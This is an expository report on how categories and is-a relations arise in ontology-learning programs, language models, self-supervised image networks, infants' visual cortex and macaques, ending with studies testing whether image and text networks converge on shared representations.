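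Statistical methods can find possible is-a relations in text that never states them. In 1999 Mark Sanderson and Bruce Croft proposed placing one term above another if it occurs in at least 80% of the documents that contain the other, but not the other way round. In 2006 Patrick Schmitz adapted this to the tags people attach to photographs on Flickr. If 90 of 100 photographs tagged "canary" are also tagged "bird", and 2,000 photographs are tagged "bird", the program puts canary under bird. If 85 of the 100 canary photographs are also tagged "cage", it wrongly puts canary under cage as well, unless hardly any other photographs have that tag. This happens because the program relies on asymmetric co-occurrence, which is not limited to is-a relations.

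Language models can write an ontology directly. In 2024, Andy Lo and three colleagues presented OLLM, a language model with seven billion parameters that they trained on Wikipedia's categories. Given an article, OLLM writes the chain of categories that leads down to that article. A program then merges the chains from many articles and removes the weakest links. The most general categories occur in almost every chain, so to keep the model from memorising them, the training often ignores links that have already appeared many times.

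Learned ontologies are hard to score. Lo and colleagues tested OLLM on a held-out part of Wikipedia's categories and compared it with a program that just copied the training links. On an F1 score that counted only exact matches, OLLM got about 9% and copying got about 13%, but this score gave no credit for reasonable answers with different wording. On a lenient score that accepted links between similar words, OLLM got about 92% and copying got about 84%, so this score barely distinguished learning from copying. Two further measures, which compare the wider structure of the graphs, separated them more clearly in OLLM's favour. Many of Wikipedia's links also mean something closer to "is about" than "is a", so even a system that reproduced them perfectly would not have produced a strict taxonomy.

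The LLMs4OL project breaks ontology learning into smaller tasks. In 2023 Hamed Babaei Giglou, Jennifer D'Souza and Sören Auer tested language models without training them for these tasks. The best scores for assigning terms to types were about 92% on WordNet, which had only four types, such as noun and verb, and about 43% on a database of place names, which had hundreds. The best score for identifying is-a links in a medical vocabulary was about 78%. In public challenges in 2024 and 2025, teams could fine-tune models or give them search tools. The 2025 challenge added the task of extracting terms and types from documents.

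In the same group's 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 still did poorly on is-a links in materials science. This may be partly because the reference ontology is one committee's choice among several reasonable ones. A model that classifies white zinfandel as a rosé loses a mark if the committee put it under zinfandel. Scores can also be too high, because WordNet and many public ontologies are on the web and a model may have read the answers during training. A high score on them is therefore weaker evidence of learning than a high score on an unpublished ontology.

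### Do models follow their own relations?

An agent can say that a canary is a bird without drawing any conclusions from it. In 2020 Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found that BERT, a language model from 2018, was good at completing "a robin is a ___" but much worse when the sentence was in the plural. In 2022 Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng found that BERT's answers were not always transitive, so it might accept two is-a relations but not the third that follows from them.

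Inheritance is a harder test because the model must apply a category's properties to a new member. In 2023 Kanishka Misra and two colleagues tested 22 models with statements about invented creatures. After reading that a wug is a canary, for example, a model should rate it as likely that a wug can fly. Many models made such inferences. But if the text also introduced a dax, a different animal, they often failed to identify which creature should have the property, and some did worse than chance. In 2024 Misra and colleagues found that worked examples and instructions helped newer models, though some seemed to rely on simple cues, such as the order of the creatures in the text.

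Juan Diego Rodriguez, Aaron Mueller and Misra then studied what determines whether models extend a property from a category to its members. Their prompts stated that a general category had a made-up property and asked whether particular members had it. The models' answers depended on membership, but the models were also more likely to extend the property to members that closely resembled the category. In an ontology, by contrast, a penguin inherits whatever is true of all birds just as fully as a sparrow does. People often reason from similarity too, as one would expect from Rips, Shoben and Smith's work on comparing features. A language model that does so may therefore imitate human judgement well but still be a poor substitute for Cyc.

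Sakata and colleagues tested consistency by editing Llama 3.1 8B. They changed only the direct parent of a place, for example by moving the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, and then asked separately about the country, the region and the continent. For Tiberias, all three answers changed to fit, with the continent changing from Asia to Africa. Overall, when the edit should have changed all three levels, the new country scored higher than the old one in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%. When the region or continent should have stayed the same, it did in 85% of cases.

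The vector for "Morocco" probably also contains "Africa", so adding it shifts several answers at once, some more easily than others. If the model had instead worked out the continent from the country, the continent should not have changed twice as often as the country did. This still makes the model's answers more consistent than they would be if every fact were separate, but that is not the same as applying a rule. The result also concerns "part of", which is transitive like is-a but is a different relation.

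These models' mistakes show that a model can succeed at stating a relation, encoding it or reasoning with it and still fail at the others, so each ability needs its own test. The mistakes don't show what language models can do now, because most of these models are small or several years old, and current ones would surely do better on the simple sentences.

### Categories that came with the text

When a language model groups canaries with birds, it is hard to say how much it has discovered, because its training text includes field guides, dictionaries, Wikipedia's categories and probably WordNet itself. Rumelhart's network had the same advantage on a small scale, since someone had listed "bird" among the canary's attributes. The language model's categories are emergent in the sense that nobody wrote them into the program, but they were already in the text.

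Removing every sentence that states an is-a relation would make little difference. Writers put "canary" near "bird" partly because they already think of canaries as birds, so Nava and Wyart's counts measure human classification as well as the world. If someone deleted the words "bird" and "animal" too, "canary" and "robin" would still share neighbours such as "nest", "wings" and "sings". But each of those words marks a distinction that English speakers found worth making, and together they serve the same purpose as the columns in the table of four living things. The model finds which of these distinctions go together, over far more words than Quillian or Cyc's staff could have entered by hand. Text written by people cannot show whether a learner could arrive at such distinctions by itself.

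## Visual categories in networks, infants and monkeys, 2012–2026

Photographs contain less human classification than text, since a picture of a canary does not include the statement that canaries are birds. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a network that researchers at Google and Stanford trained on unlabelled pictures and presented in 2012. They trained it for three days on 1,000 computers, using one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network was a sparse autoencoder, like those that researchers now train on language models, except that it had to reconstruct the pixels of a frame.

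To find units that responded to particular things, the researchers then showed the network 10,000 pictures of cat faces mixed with about 18,000 other pictures and measured how well each unit's activity separated the two. The best unit, which became famous as the network's "cat neuron", was right 74.8% of the time. It was a rather poor cat detector, since answering "no cat" every time would have been right 64.8% of the time. The best unit for human faces scored 81.7% against the same baseline. When the researchers retrained the network without the frames in which a face detector had found a face, the best face unit's score fell to 72.5%, about as low as a simple filter's. The unit's sensitivity to faces therefore came from the data and not just from the network's design.

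Le and colleagues trained the network without labels but used labels to find the cat unit, testing all the units on pictures that people had already sorted into cats and other things. Nothing in the network marked this unit as more important than the rest, so someone who did not already have the category would have had trouble finding it.

### Learning from two views of one picture

A network that must rebuild every pixel has to keep track of details such as the exact pattern of leaves behind a bird. Many later methods avoid this by comparing two views of a picture, such as different crops. In contrastive learning, training makes the vectors for two views of the same picture more similar, and the vectors for different pictures less similar. A common formula for the error is

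error = −log [ e^(s₊/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ) ]

where s₊ is the similarity between the two views, and the sum runs over that pair and the pairs that the first view forms with other pictures. The number τ sets how much weight the most similar pictures get.

Suppose one crop of a canary photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to another crop of the same photograph, 0.7 to a photograph of a different canary, and 0.1 to a photograph of an oak. With τ at 0.1, the error is 0.13. If the similarity to the second canary fell to 0.1, the error would drop below 0.001. The error is therefore lower when the network separates the two canaries than when it groups them into one category. Networks tend to group them anyway, probably because one crop may show the bird's head and the other its tail. To match two crops that share few pixels, the network needs features that both have, such as feathers, which the other canary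 also has.

DINO, a method that researchers at Facebook introduced in 2021, does not need to push different pictures apart. It trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student receives one view of a picture and has to predict the teacher's output for another view. Only the student learns from its errors. After each step, the program moves the teacher's connection weights slightly towards the student's:

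teacher = m × teacher + (1 − m) × student

where m is just below 1. This approach is called self-distillation. The two copies could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every picture, so the designers have to prevent that. DINO does so partly by subtracting the teacher's average output, and the latest version, DINOv3, spreads each batch of pictures evenly over about 256,000 possible outputs. These outputs work somewhat like unnamed categories. Their number and the even spread are therefore assumptions about how finely the world divides, much like the parameter *c* in Anderson's model.

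Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, removed parts of this procedure one at a time to find out which ones matter. They tested whether the network could match a point in one picture, such as a cat's left ear, to the corresponding point on a different cat in another picture.

| Training | Points matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Two large crops and eight small ones (DINO) | 32.0% |
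| The same, plus predicting hidden patches (DINOv2) | 42.5% |
| Two large crops only | 31.2% |
| Two copies of one crop that differ only in colour and the like | 20.1% |
| Crops from two different pictures of the same category | 7.3% |
| Predicting hidden patches only | 6.8% |

Pairing two large crops of the same picture worked nearly as well as the original method. Pairing different pictures from one category did much worse, even though it in effect gave the network the category labels. Matching parts and recognising categories are different abilities, since removing the small crops barely affected the matching of parts but lowered classification accuracy from 79.1% to 72.4%.

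*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of the same name, with 6.7 billion adjustable weights, that learned without labels from selected pictures. The team started with about 17 billion public images from Instagram, clustered them using vectors from DINOv2, and drew evenly from the clusters to obtain 1.689 billion. They added pictures that resembled those in existing research collections, and in 10% of the training steps they used only ImageNet, whose categories come from WordNet. In shorter trial runs, this selection raised accuracy on a test of plant and animal species from 70.1% to 87.0%. Human categories therefore influenced which pictures the network saw.

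### Measuring the groups

Researchers usually test such a network by keeping its weights fixed and comparing its vectors with human labels. They may give a new picture the most common label among the labelled pictures with the most similar vectors, or train a simple classifier on the vectors. In the trial runs, DINOv3 reached 84.6% with the first method and 87.2% with the second on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Both methods use labels to assign categories. A classifier can also find a category that accounts for only a small part of the differences between vectors, so a high score does not mean the category is one of the network's main divisions.

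Clustering the vectors is a stricter test, because it uses the labels only to score the result. One score is the share of the information in the labels that the clusters supply, corrected for chance. Suppose a clustering puts the canary with the salmon and the oak with the rose. Before the correction, it supplies the one bit needed to tell animals from plants, but only half of the two bits needed to tell the four kinds apart.

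In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) used networks trained only on ImageNet to cluster the pictures in 26 collections. On wildlife photographs of 10,000 species, the networks scored high for broad groups, such as plants and animals or birds and mammals, but none scored above 10% for species.

Clusters can be sensible even when they score low. On photographs of house numbers, they followed the colour and font of the digits rather than the digit's identity, which the dataset's makers had in mind. Backgrounds are a more serious problem. When Lowe and colleagues moved objects from backgrounds typical of their category to random ones, agreement with the labels fell from 65% to 44% for a contrastive network and from 73% to 61% for a DINO network of the same size. A contrastive network has to recognise the whole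 picture, and the two crops usually share a background as well as a bird, so information about the background helps it match them. COBWEB's criterion similarly favoured sorting Ann's and Ben's photographs by photographer.

### Units for faces, bodies, scenes and words

In people, some parts of the visual cortex respond much more strongly to faces than to anything else, and others respond most strongly to bodies, scenes or written words. Damage to a face region can leave a person unable to recognise faces but able to recognise most other things. Many researchers have taken this as evidence that the brain has a separate mechanism for each of these categories, and that evolution may have supplied the one for faces.

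Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, looked for units specialised for particular categories in AlexNet, an image network design from 2012. They trained it on ImageNet without labels, using a method closely related to contrastive learning. They then showed it the pictures that brain researchers use to locate face regions and other category-selective regions, and recorded which units responded more strongly to one category than to the others. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units preferred faces, bodies, scenes or words. In an untrained network the figure was 14.6%, but these preferences were weaker and did not carry over to a second set of pictures.

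The researchers also switched off the units that preferred each category, one category at a time, and measured which of ImageNet's 1,000 categories the network then recognised less well. The patterns of damage from switching off the face units and the scene units had a correlation of −0.21, and the average correlation between any two of the four patterns was close to zero. If the units had been interchangeable, the patterns would have been similar.

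A learner can thus develop units that look like a separate mechanism for faces without anyone having designed one. This weakens the argument that brain regions must be inborn because they are specialised, but it does not show how the brain gets its regions. The result also depends on the training pictures. Prince and colleagues point out that a contrastive network trained only on faces would learn to tell faces apart. ImageNet contains many people, rooms and signs because humans took and chose its photographs.

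### Core knowledge and its rivals

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has long argued that infants start with a small number of specialised systems, which she calls core knowledge. In 2007 she and Katherine Kinzler listed four systems, for objects, agents and their actions, number, and space, and suggested a possible fifth for social partners. The object system leads infants to expect a thing to hold together as it moves and not to jump from one place to another. Such a system is more like a small ontology than a clustering is, because it includes rules about how the members of a category behave. But core knowledge has no categories such as "cat" or "tree", so even on Spelke's view infants must acquire most of the categories that people use.

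Other researchers think evolution supplied particular visual categories that mattered for survival, especially faces. Still others think infants learn categories from patterns in what they see, using the same general ability that they use for other patterns. An intermediate view is that the visual cortex starts with a crude layout, such as a map of the field of view, and experience determines what each part specialises in.

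The most direct way to compare these views is to raise animals without some ordinary experience. In 2008 Yoichi Sugita reported that macaques that had seen no faces for months after birth still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that macaques raised without seeing faces developed brain regions for other categories but not the usual ones for faces. Both results could hold if an inborn preference makes infants look at faces and the face regions form only after a lot of looking. But in 2020 N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found that a face region in people blind from birth responded when they felt model faces with their hands, so seeing cannot be the only way to develop one.

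### Two-month-olds in a scanner

Until recently, most evidence about infants' categories came from where they look and for how long. This method can miss categories, because an infant might distinguish cats from trees without looking longer at either. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, instead measured brain activity with a scanner that tracks changes in blood oxygen. The infants lay awake, looking up at pictures that grew larger to hold their attention, while nursery rhymes played through headphones. After discarding scans with too much movement, the researchers had usable data from 101 infants at two months, 44 at nine months, and 17 adults.

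The researchers used three pictures from each of 12 categories, which were cats, crabs, birds, squirrels, rubber ducks, dishware, food, towels, fences, trees, shopping carts and supermarket shelves. For each brain region and age group, they made a table showing how similar the patterns of brain activity were for every pair of pictures. They then correlated the infants' table with the adults', or with an ideal table in which, for example, all animals are alike and different from everything else.

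| Measure | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex: match with adults | 0.79 | 0.79 | – |
| Ventral cortex: match with adults | 0.58 | 0.65 | – |
| Ventral cortex: animate against inanimate | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Ventral cortex: large against small inanimate things | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Lateral object cortex: match with adults | 0.12 | 0.30 | – |
| Lateral object cortex: agreement between halves of the group | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

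In adults, the ventral cortex, on the underside of the brain, is the area whose responses depend most on what kind of thing is seen. In infants, it already distinguished the 12 categories at two months, as well as animals from other things, and the distinction between animals and other things was much stronger by nine months. The result held after the researchers controlled for the size, elongation, colour and compactness of the shapes. Earlier studies of infants' looking had found no sign that they distinguish animate from inanimate things before about ten months.

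The lateral object cortex, on the side of the brain, responds strongly to objects in adults but showed no reliable categories in infants. The scanner's signal there was about as good as in the early visual cortex, so poor measurement is an unlikely explanation. Anatomists place this region earlier in visual processing than the front part of the ventral cortex. If each stage had to mature before the next could begin, the ventral cortex should not have had categories first.

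These categories differ from a biologist's. The researchers counted trees as inanimate, and in all three age groups the brain patterns for rubber ducks grouped with those for animals, so the division is closer to "looks like an animal" than to "is alive". The four simple properties also leave out many others that animals in pictures tend to share, such as eyes or curved outlines. The researchers had chosen the pictures partly because they produced strong and distinct responses in adults, which may have made adult-like categories easier to find in infants. The results are also averages over many infants. A two-month-old's table of similarities was no closer to the same child's table at nine months than to another child's, probably because data from a single infant are noisy.

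In another study, the first categories seem to appear later. Yan and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 45 infants aged 3 to 15 months. They showed about four pictures per second, and every fifth picture belonged to the same category. If an infant's brain responds differently to that category than to the others, its activity contains a rhythm at the rate of every fifth picture. No category produced this rhythm at 3 to 4 months. Faces produced it at 4 to 6 months, and limbs and places at around 6 to 8 months.

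The two studies conflict less than the infants' ages suggest. The electrodes that picked up responses to faces lay over the side of the head, near the region that O'Doherty and colleagues found to be late in developing. O'Doherty's infants also saw no human faces, and they saw each picture for three seconds, while the younger infants in the electrical study had less than a quarter of a second. The order that Yan and colleagues found fits learning from experience, since head cameras show that faces take up about 25% of what infants see in the first three months and hands less than 10%, whereas by 12 to 15 months each accounts for about 20%. The order also fits an inborn head start for faces.

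### Inborn, or learned in two months

O'Doherty and colleagues also ran their 36 pictures through three versions of AlexNet: one untrained, one trained to name ImageNet's categories from labels, and one trained on unlabelled pictures by a contrastive method. They compared each network's table of similarities between the pictures with those from the brain. The trained networks matched better than the untrained one at every age. In all age groups, the ventral cortex was most similar to the networks' later layers, which respond to more complex features. The network trained without labels gave broadly the same results as the one trained with them, and some of its layers matched infants' ventral cortex better than they matched adults'.

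The match with the trained networks shows that a learner could get features like the infants' from pictures alone, without names, but not that the infants got them that way. Natural selection worked on animals that saw trees, food and other animals, and it could have produced brains that respond to the same features before they have seen anything. Training a network takes over a million photographs and may resemble evolution as much as it resembles an infant's two months of looking.

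Even the study's youngest infants had two months of experience, and without scans of newborns nobody can tell what was present at birth. O'Doherty and colleagues doubt that experience explains everything, because infants at this age still see few details and little colour. They suggest that an inborn readiness to distinguish categories makes later learning faster. The researchers counted age from the due date, and 29 of the 130 infants they scanned at two months had been born early, so these infants had been looking at the world for longer than others counted as the same age. If their categories were more advanced, that would be evidence for learning. The team has said that it will make this comparison in later work.

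### Through a child's eyes

ImageNet's neatly framed pictures of a thousand kinds of object are a poor imitation of what infants see. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and three colleagues trained a network on video from a camera that one child had worn on his head, off and on, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of his waking life and provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The researchers used a contrastive method to make the vector for each frame similar to the vector for what someone was saying at that moment. When they then gave the network a word and four pictures from the same recordings, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

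The speech makes this weaker evidence about unlabelled data, because a parent who says "look at the ball" supplies a label, though an unreliable one. But Emin Orhan, Vaibhav Gupta and Brenden Lake had already trained networks on such video without speech in 2020, and a simple classifier could identify many everyday categories from the networks' vectors.

In *Models trained on infant views are more predictive of infant visual cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2025) compared their scans of two-month-olds with Vong's network and with CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Vong's network matched the infants' ventral cortex better than CLIP did, but CLIP was the better match for adults. The child's point of view may explain the infant result, but CLIP was also trained on several hundred times as many pictures and a different kind of text. A fairer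 test would compare networks trained on equal numbers of pictures from a child's camera and from the web. The child who wore the camera for Vong's video was also at least four months older than the infants in the scanner, and could sit up and, later, walk around.

Researchers have more control over what a newborn chick sees. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object was shown on a screen, and simulated what an animal would see as it moved around such a chamber. Networks that learned from these images without labels could recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks could. A young animal's limited experience can therefore be enough for a network to learn to recognise an object. But recognising one object from all sides is only a first step towards learning a category, which has to include different objects.

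### What three macaques could learn

Monkeys have eyes and a visual cortex much like ours, but no language. *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization* (Zhang, Okazawa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they can categorize images using vision alone. Three macaques used touchscreens attached to their cages. In each trial, a monkey dragged a picture into one of two grey boxes and got juice if it chose the right one. The monkeys had to work out each rule, such as that animals go left, from the rewards alone. Over about 315,000 trials, they learned more than ten such rules.

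Within three days, the monkeys could sort animate from inanimate things with 85–90% accuracy. The experimenters then trained them on 100 pictures per rule from THINGS, a collection of photographs of more than 1,800 kinds of object, and tested them on thousands of new pictures. The monkeys sorted 75–93% of these correctly when distinguishing animate from inanimate things, natural from artificial things, and mammals from other animals. They did about equally well on kinds of object that had not appeared in training, so they cannot have relied only on matching new pictures to remembered pictures of the same kind of object.

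Several controls ruled out simple tricks. The monkeys still told animals from other things in cartoons and black silhouettes, and mammals from other animals when the experimenters had distorted the fur's texture. When the experimenters assigned kinds of object to the two boxes at random, the monkeys did worse on new pictures of the same objects. Some mistakes were understandable, since the monkeys often misclassified a coiled snake and a roast chicken that the experimenters had counted as inanimate.

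The monkeys also learned to separate large objects from small ones and indoor scenes from outdoor ones. But on new pictures of things related to fire, such as lighters, or water, such as taps, they were right only 46–64% of the time. For objects from Western and Eastern cultures, such as Easter eggs and mooncakes, they did no better than guessing. People did both tasks almost perfectly. The monkeys had grown up in a laboratory, and Wang asks whether monkeys with richer experience could learn the cultural rules too. That seems possible in principle, because an animal that had often seen mooncakes beside Chinese knots would have a reason to group them.

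The researchers gave the same tasks to image networks by training a simple classifier on each network's vectors for the training pictures. Networks trained without text did poorly on the same tasks as the monkeys, scoring 53–75% at telling fire from water and 46–60% at telling Western from Eastern objects. CLIP, which was trained on captions, did better and scored above chance on both. Over all the tasks, the monkeys' pattern of successes and mistakes was closest to that of the networks trained without text, while people's was closest to that of CLIP and a similar network.

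Most of these networks, including AlexNet, were trained without text but still learned human categories from ImageNet's labels. Only the original DINO learned without labels. Networks trained on pictures alone may also pick up some language if they are large enough. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) showed 14 networks pictures that each contained one written word. In the two largest DINOv3 networks, the capital's name was among the ten words most similar to the country's name, out of 1,560 others, for 60% of countries. This was slightly more often than in a version of CLIP. Brand names also grouped by industry, and the vector for a written word such as "tiger" tended to resemble those for pictures of tigers. DINOv2 showed almost none of these patterns. The networks had never received a caption, but their training pictures presumably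 included many signs, maps and packages. DINOv3 might therefore be better than the original DINO at telling Western objects from Eastern ones, but possibly because of writing in its training pictures rather than visual differences a monkey could see.

It is also uncertain whether the monkeys used the same rules as people, a question raised in a referee report published with the study by Zhang and colleagues. Pictures that were hard for monkeys tended to be hard for people, but the correlations were only 0.30 to 0.43. A monkey may separate "animate" pictures from the rest by a combination of outlines that happens to work for nearly all of them, without any idea of what being alive involves.

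The main limitation is that the juice served as a label, because it showed the monkeys after every training trial whether they were right. The experiments show which categories a macaque can draw from its vision when trained to, much as a classifier shows which categories are available in a network's vectors. They leave open which categories form without such training. The monkeys learned the real categories faster than random groups, but they might have learned to sort spiky things from smooth ones just as quickly. In 2015 Rishi Rajalingham and colleagues rewarded monkeys for matching individual objects, not broader categories. The monkeys confused much the same objects as people did, but their mistakes did not clearly divide into animate and inanimate. A 2025 experiment with a different task seems to suggest that they do. The monkeys in the 2026 study also learned only one rule at a time.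 Nobody tested whether a monkey that could pick out mammals would apply to them what it had learned about animals in general, as it would if it represented mammals as a kind of animal (an is-a relation) and did not just have two separate ways of sorting pictures.

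## Whether different learners arrive at the same categories

A learner's categories may depend as much on its design as on what it has seen. If learners with different designs and experience form the same categories, design is a less likely explanation, and the data, or the world behind them, may determine the categories. The evidence so far in this report is mixed. Steels's agents could build different trees of distinctions from the same objects, and sparse autoencoders trained on the same data find partly different features. But image networks trained with and without labels resemble infants' visual cortex about equally well.

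Agreement has other possible causes. Two cameras with a channel for green light will both classify emeralds as green and not grue, because their makers gave them the same bias. Two networks may also learn the same categories because people chose their training data in the same way.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large networks are converging on a single way of representing things, whatever their design, task or kind of data. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either will recover the same statistical model of the reality that produces them.

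Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different networks might learn similar representations. Training a network on more tasks leaves fewer representations that are good enough for all of them. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend towards simple solutions, which further narrows the range they are likely to learn.

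"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives a mathematical argument for an idealised world that consists of a series of events. Each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either. A picture of a canary therefore appears near a picture of a nest exactly as often as the matching sentences appear near each other. Some contrastive methods learn to distinguish observations that occurred close together from random pairs. The dot product of the vectors for two observations then approaches, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times more often the two occur together than chance predicts. Levy and Goldberg found the same quantity in word2vec. Because the probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences, the dot products are too.

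The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that pictures and sentences carry the same information. Real pictures and sentences don't, since "a canary on a branch" could describe many different photographs. The argument still works rather well for colours, though. Language models arrange colours roughly as people perceive them, and so does a calculation based on how often colours occur together in photographs.

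### Counting shared neighbours

Two networks' vectors can't be compared number by number, because the axes differ. Huh and colleagues therefore compare which items each network places close together. They take *n* pictures with captions, and for each one list the *k* nearest pictures according to an image network and the *k* nearest captions according to a language model. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two lists for item *i*, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is

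score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Suppose the canary's photograph shows it among oak leaves, and *k* is 1.

| Item | Nearest picture | Nearest caption | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | Oak | Salmon | no |
| Salmon | Canary | Canary | yes |
| Oak | Rose | Rose | yes |
| Rose | Oak | Oak | yes |

The score is 3/4, compared with 1/3 for guessing. If *k* were 3, each list would contain all the other items, so the score would be 1 regardless of what the networks had learned. The score therefore means little unless we know how large *k* is relative to *n*.

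Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared the ten nearest neighbours (*k* = 10) of each item across models. Better language models agreed more with image networks, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The researchers left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

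Agreement also varies widely between pictures. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, rotated the vectors of four image networks to match one another as closely as possible, then measured how far apart the networks still placed each picture. On the pictures where the image networks agreed most, their agreement with language models was up to twice as high as on the others. There may be fewer ways to describe some things than others, although nobody has yet worked out what the high-agreement pictures have in common.

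### Fifteen million pictures

With only 1,024 pictures, two items can be neighbours only because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with larger collections. For one image network and one language model, the score at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 pictures. In the larger collection, the two can find different but good matches for the same item. Given a photograph of a car, the image network can find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

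Some comparisons still show agreement in a larger collection. Pairs of language models and pairs of image networks scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Picture–caption agreement also held steady when Koepke and colleagues let *k* grow to 1% of the collection. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 pictures, so agreement at this scale means roughly that cars are near other cars.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that a fixed *k* makes the test finer as the collection grows, which accounts for at least part of the fall. They measured how quickly scores fell on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 pictures. Each doubling cut the typical picture–caption score by about a third and the score for two image networks by about 14%. For two copies of a language model trained from different random seeds, the drop was under 1%. Such large differences between pairs are hard to explain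 unless pictures and text lead to different fine distinctions.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether captions leave out too much by having a language model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures. Longer captions improved the agreement between pictures and text, but only up to 100 to 250 words, and it stayed well below the agreement between two image networks. The researchers also compared the image and text networks using only the strongest patterns in each one's vectors, which are much like the modes of Saxe and colleagues. The correlation between the two networks' distances was highest, at 0.75, with three patterns, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Saxe's network learned broad distinctions first, and these seem to be the ones on which pictures and text agree.

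The boundary between coarse and fine is less clear than this suggests. Within single ImageNet categories, picture–text agreement was 77–85% as high as agreement between image networks, but only 51–58% as high for the ordering of all pictures together.

The original trend has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that models that scored better on reasoning tests no longer agreed more with the image network. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain word prediction.

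### Shuffled captions

Some measures give high similarity scores to networks that have nothing in common. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the similarities in a collection at once, and its value for unrelated vectors rises with their number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best pair, which gives deeper networks more chances of a chance match. Larger models have both longer vectors and more layers, so they can score as more alike even when they are not.

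Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layers. If *c* is roughly the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, a score *s* becomes

corrected score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

or 0 if *s* is below *c*. A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 shrinks to 0.125.

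CKA scores correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for nearest-neighbour scores stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on an overall layout. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

That comparison changes two things at once, because CKA covers the whole collection and also takes distances into account. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. It compared whole collections without comparing distances by using the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. All 204 pairs of image and language networks shared more links than expected by chance, and more capable models generally shared more. The paper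 then gave a shared neighbour or link full credit only if the networks also agreed on the distance between the two items. When a 10% difference in distance removed about 60% of the credit, the neighbour scores fell to 39% of their previous level and the tree scores to 35%. At both scales, the networks agreed much more on which items are related than on how closely they are related.

Shi and colleagues doubt that the trees add much to the nearest-neighbour comparison. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the networks shared. The tree score is therefore mostly the neighbour score with *k* = 1. The other links also matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but the matches did not clearly increase in larger models.

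They also doubt that correcting for chance settles the question of overall layout. The table shows the correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with image networks, for four model families.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead of picking the best pair, the correction did not reverse the trend in any model family. But rescaling the vectors differently changed the middle-layer trend for BLOOMZ from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in its neighbour scores from 0.84 to −0.92. Two of the families also have only three model sizes, so these trends don't support strong conclusions in either direction.

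### What the four studies disagree about

Shi and colleagues order the tests by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first must also pass the second. Networks that agree on every distance must agree on every neighbour, but the reverse does not hold. Neither agreement on neighbours nor agreement on spanning trees guarantees the other. The 2024 claim is at the top of the order, since two learners in the idealised world agree on all distances, but the evidence for it came from comparing neighbours, a test near the bottom.

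Much of the apparent conflict then disappears. The "local" neighbourhoods of Gröger and colleagues contain ten of 1,024 items, or about 1%, which Koepke and colleagues call a coarse scale, and both groups found agreement between networks at that scale. Gröger and colleagues also found, as did You and colleagues, that networks match poorly on distances.

Researchers still disagree about whether overall layouts become more alike as models improve, and the evidence doesn't settle this. They also disagree about whether spanning trees show a separate, global kind of agreement, but the 88% figure means that most of the tree score repeats other evidence. The measurements do support the claim that pictures and text lead to many of the same broad groups. They don't establish is-a relations, because two things can be close together without either being a kind of the other.

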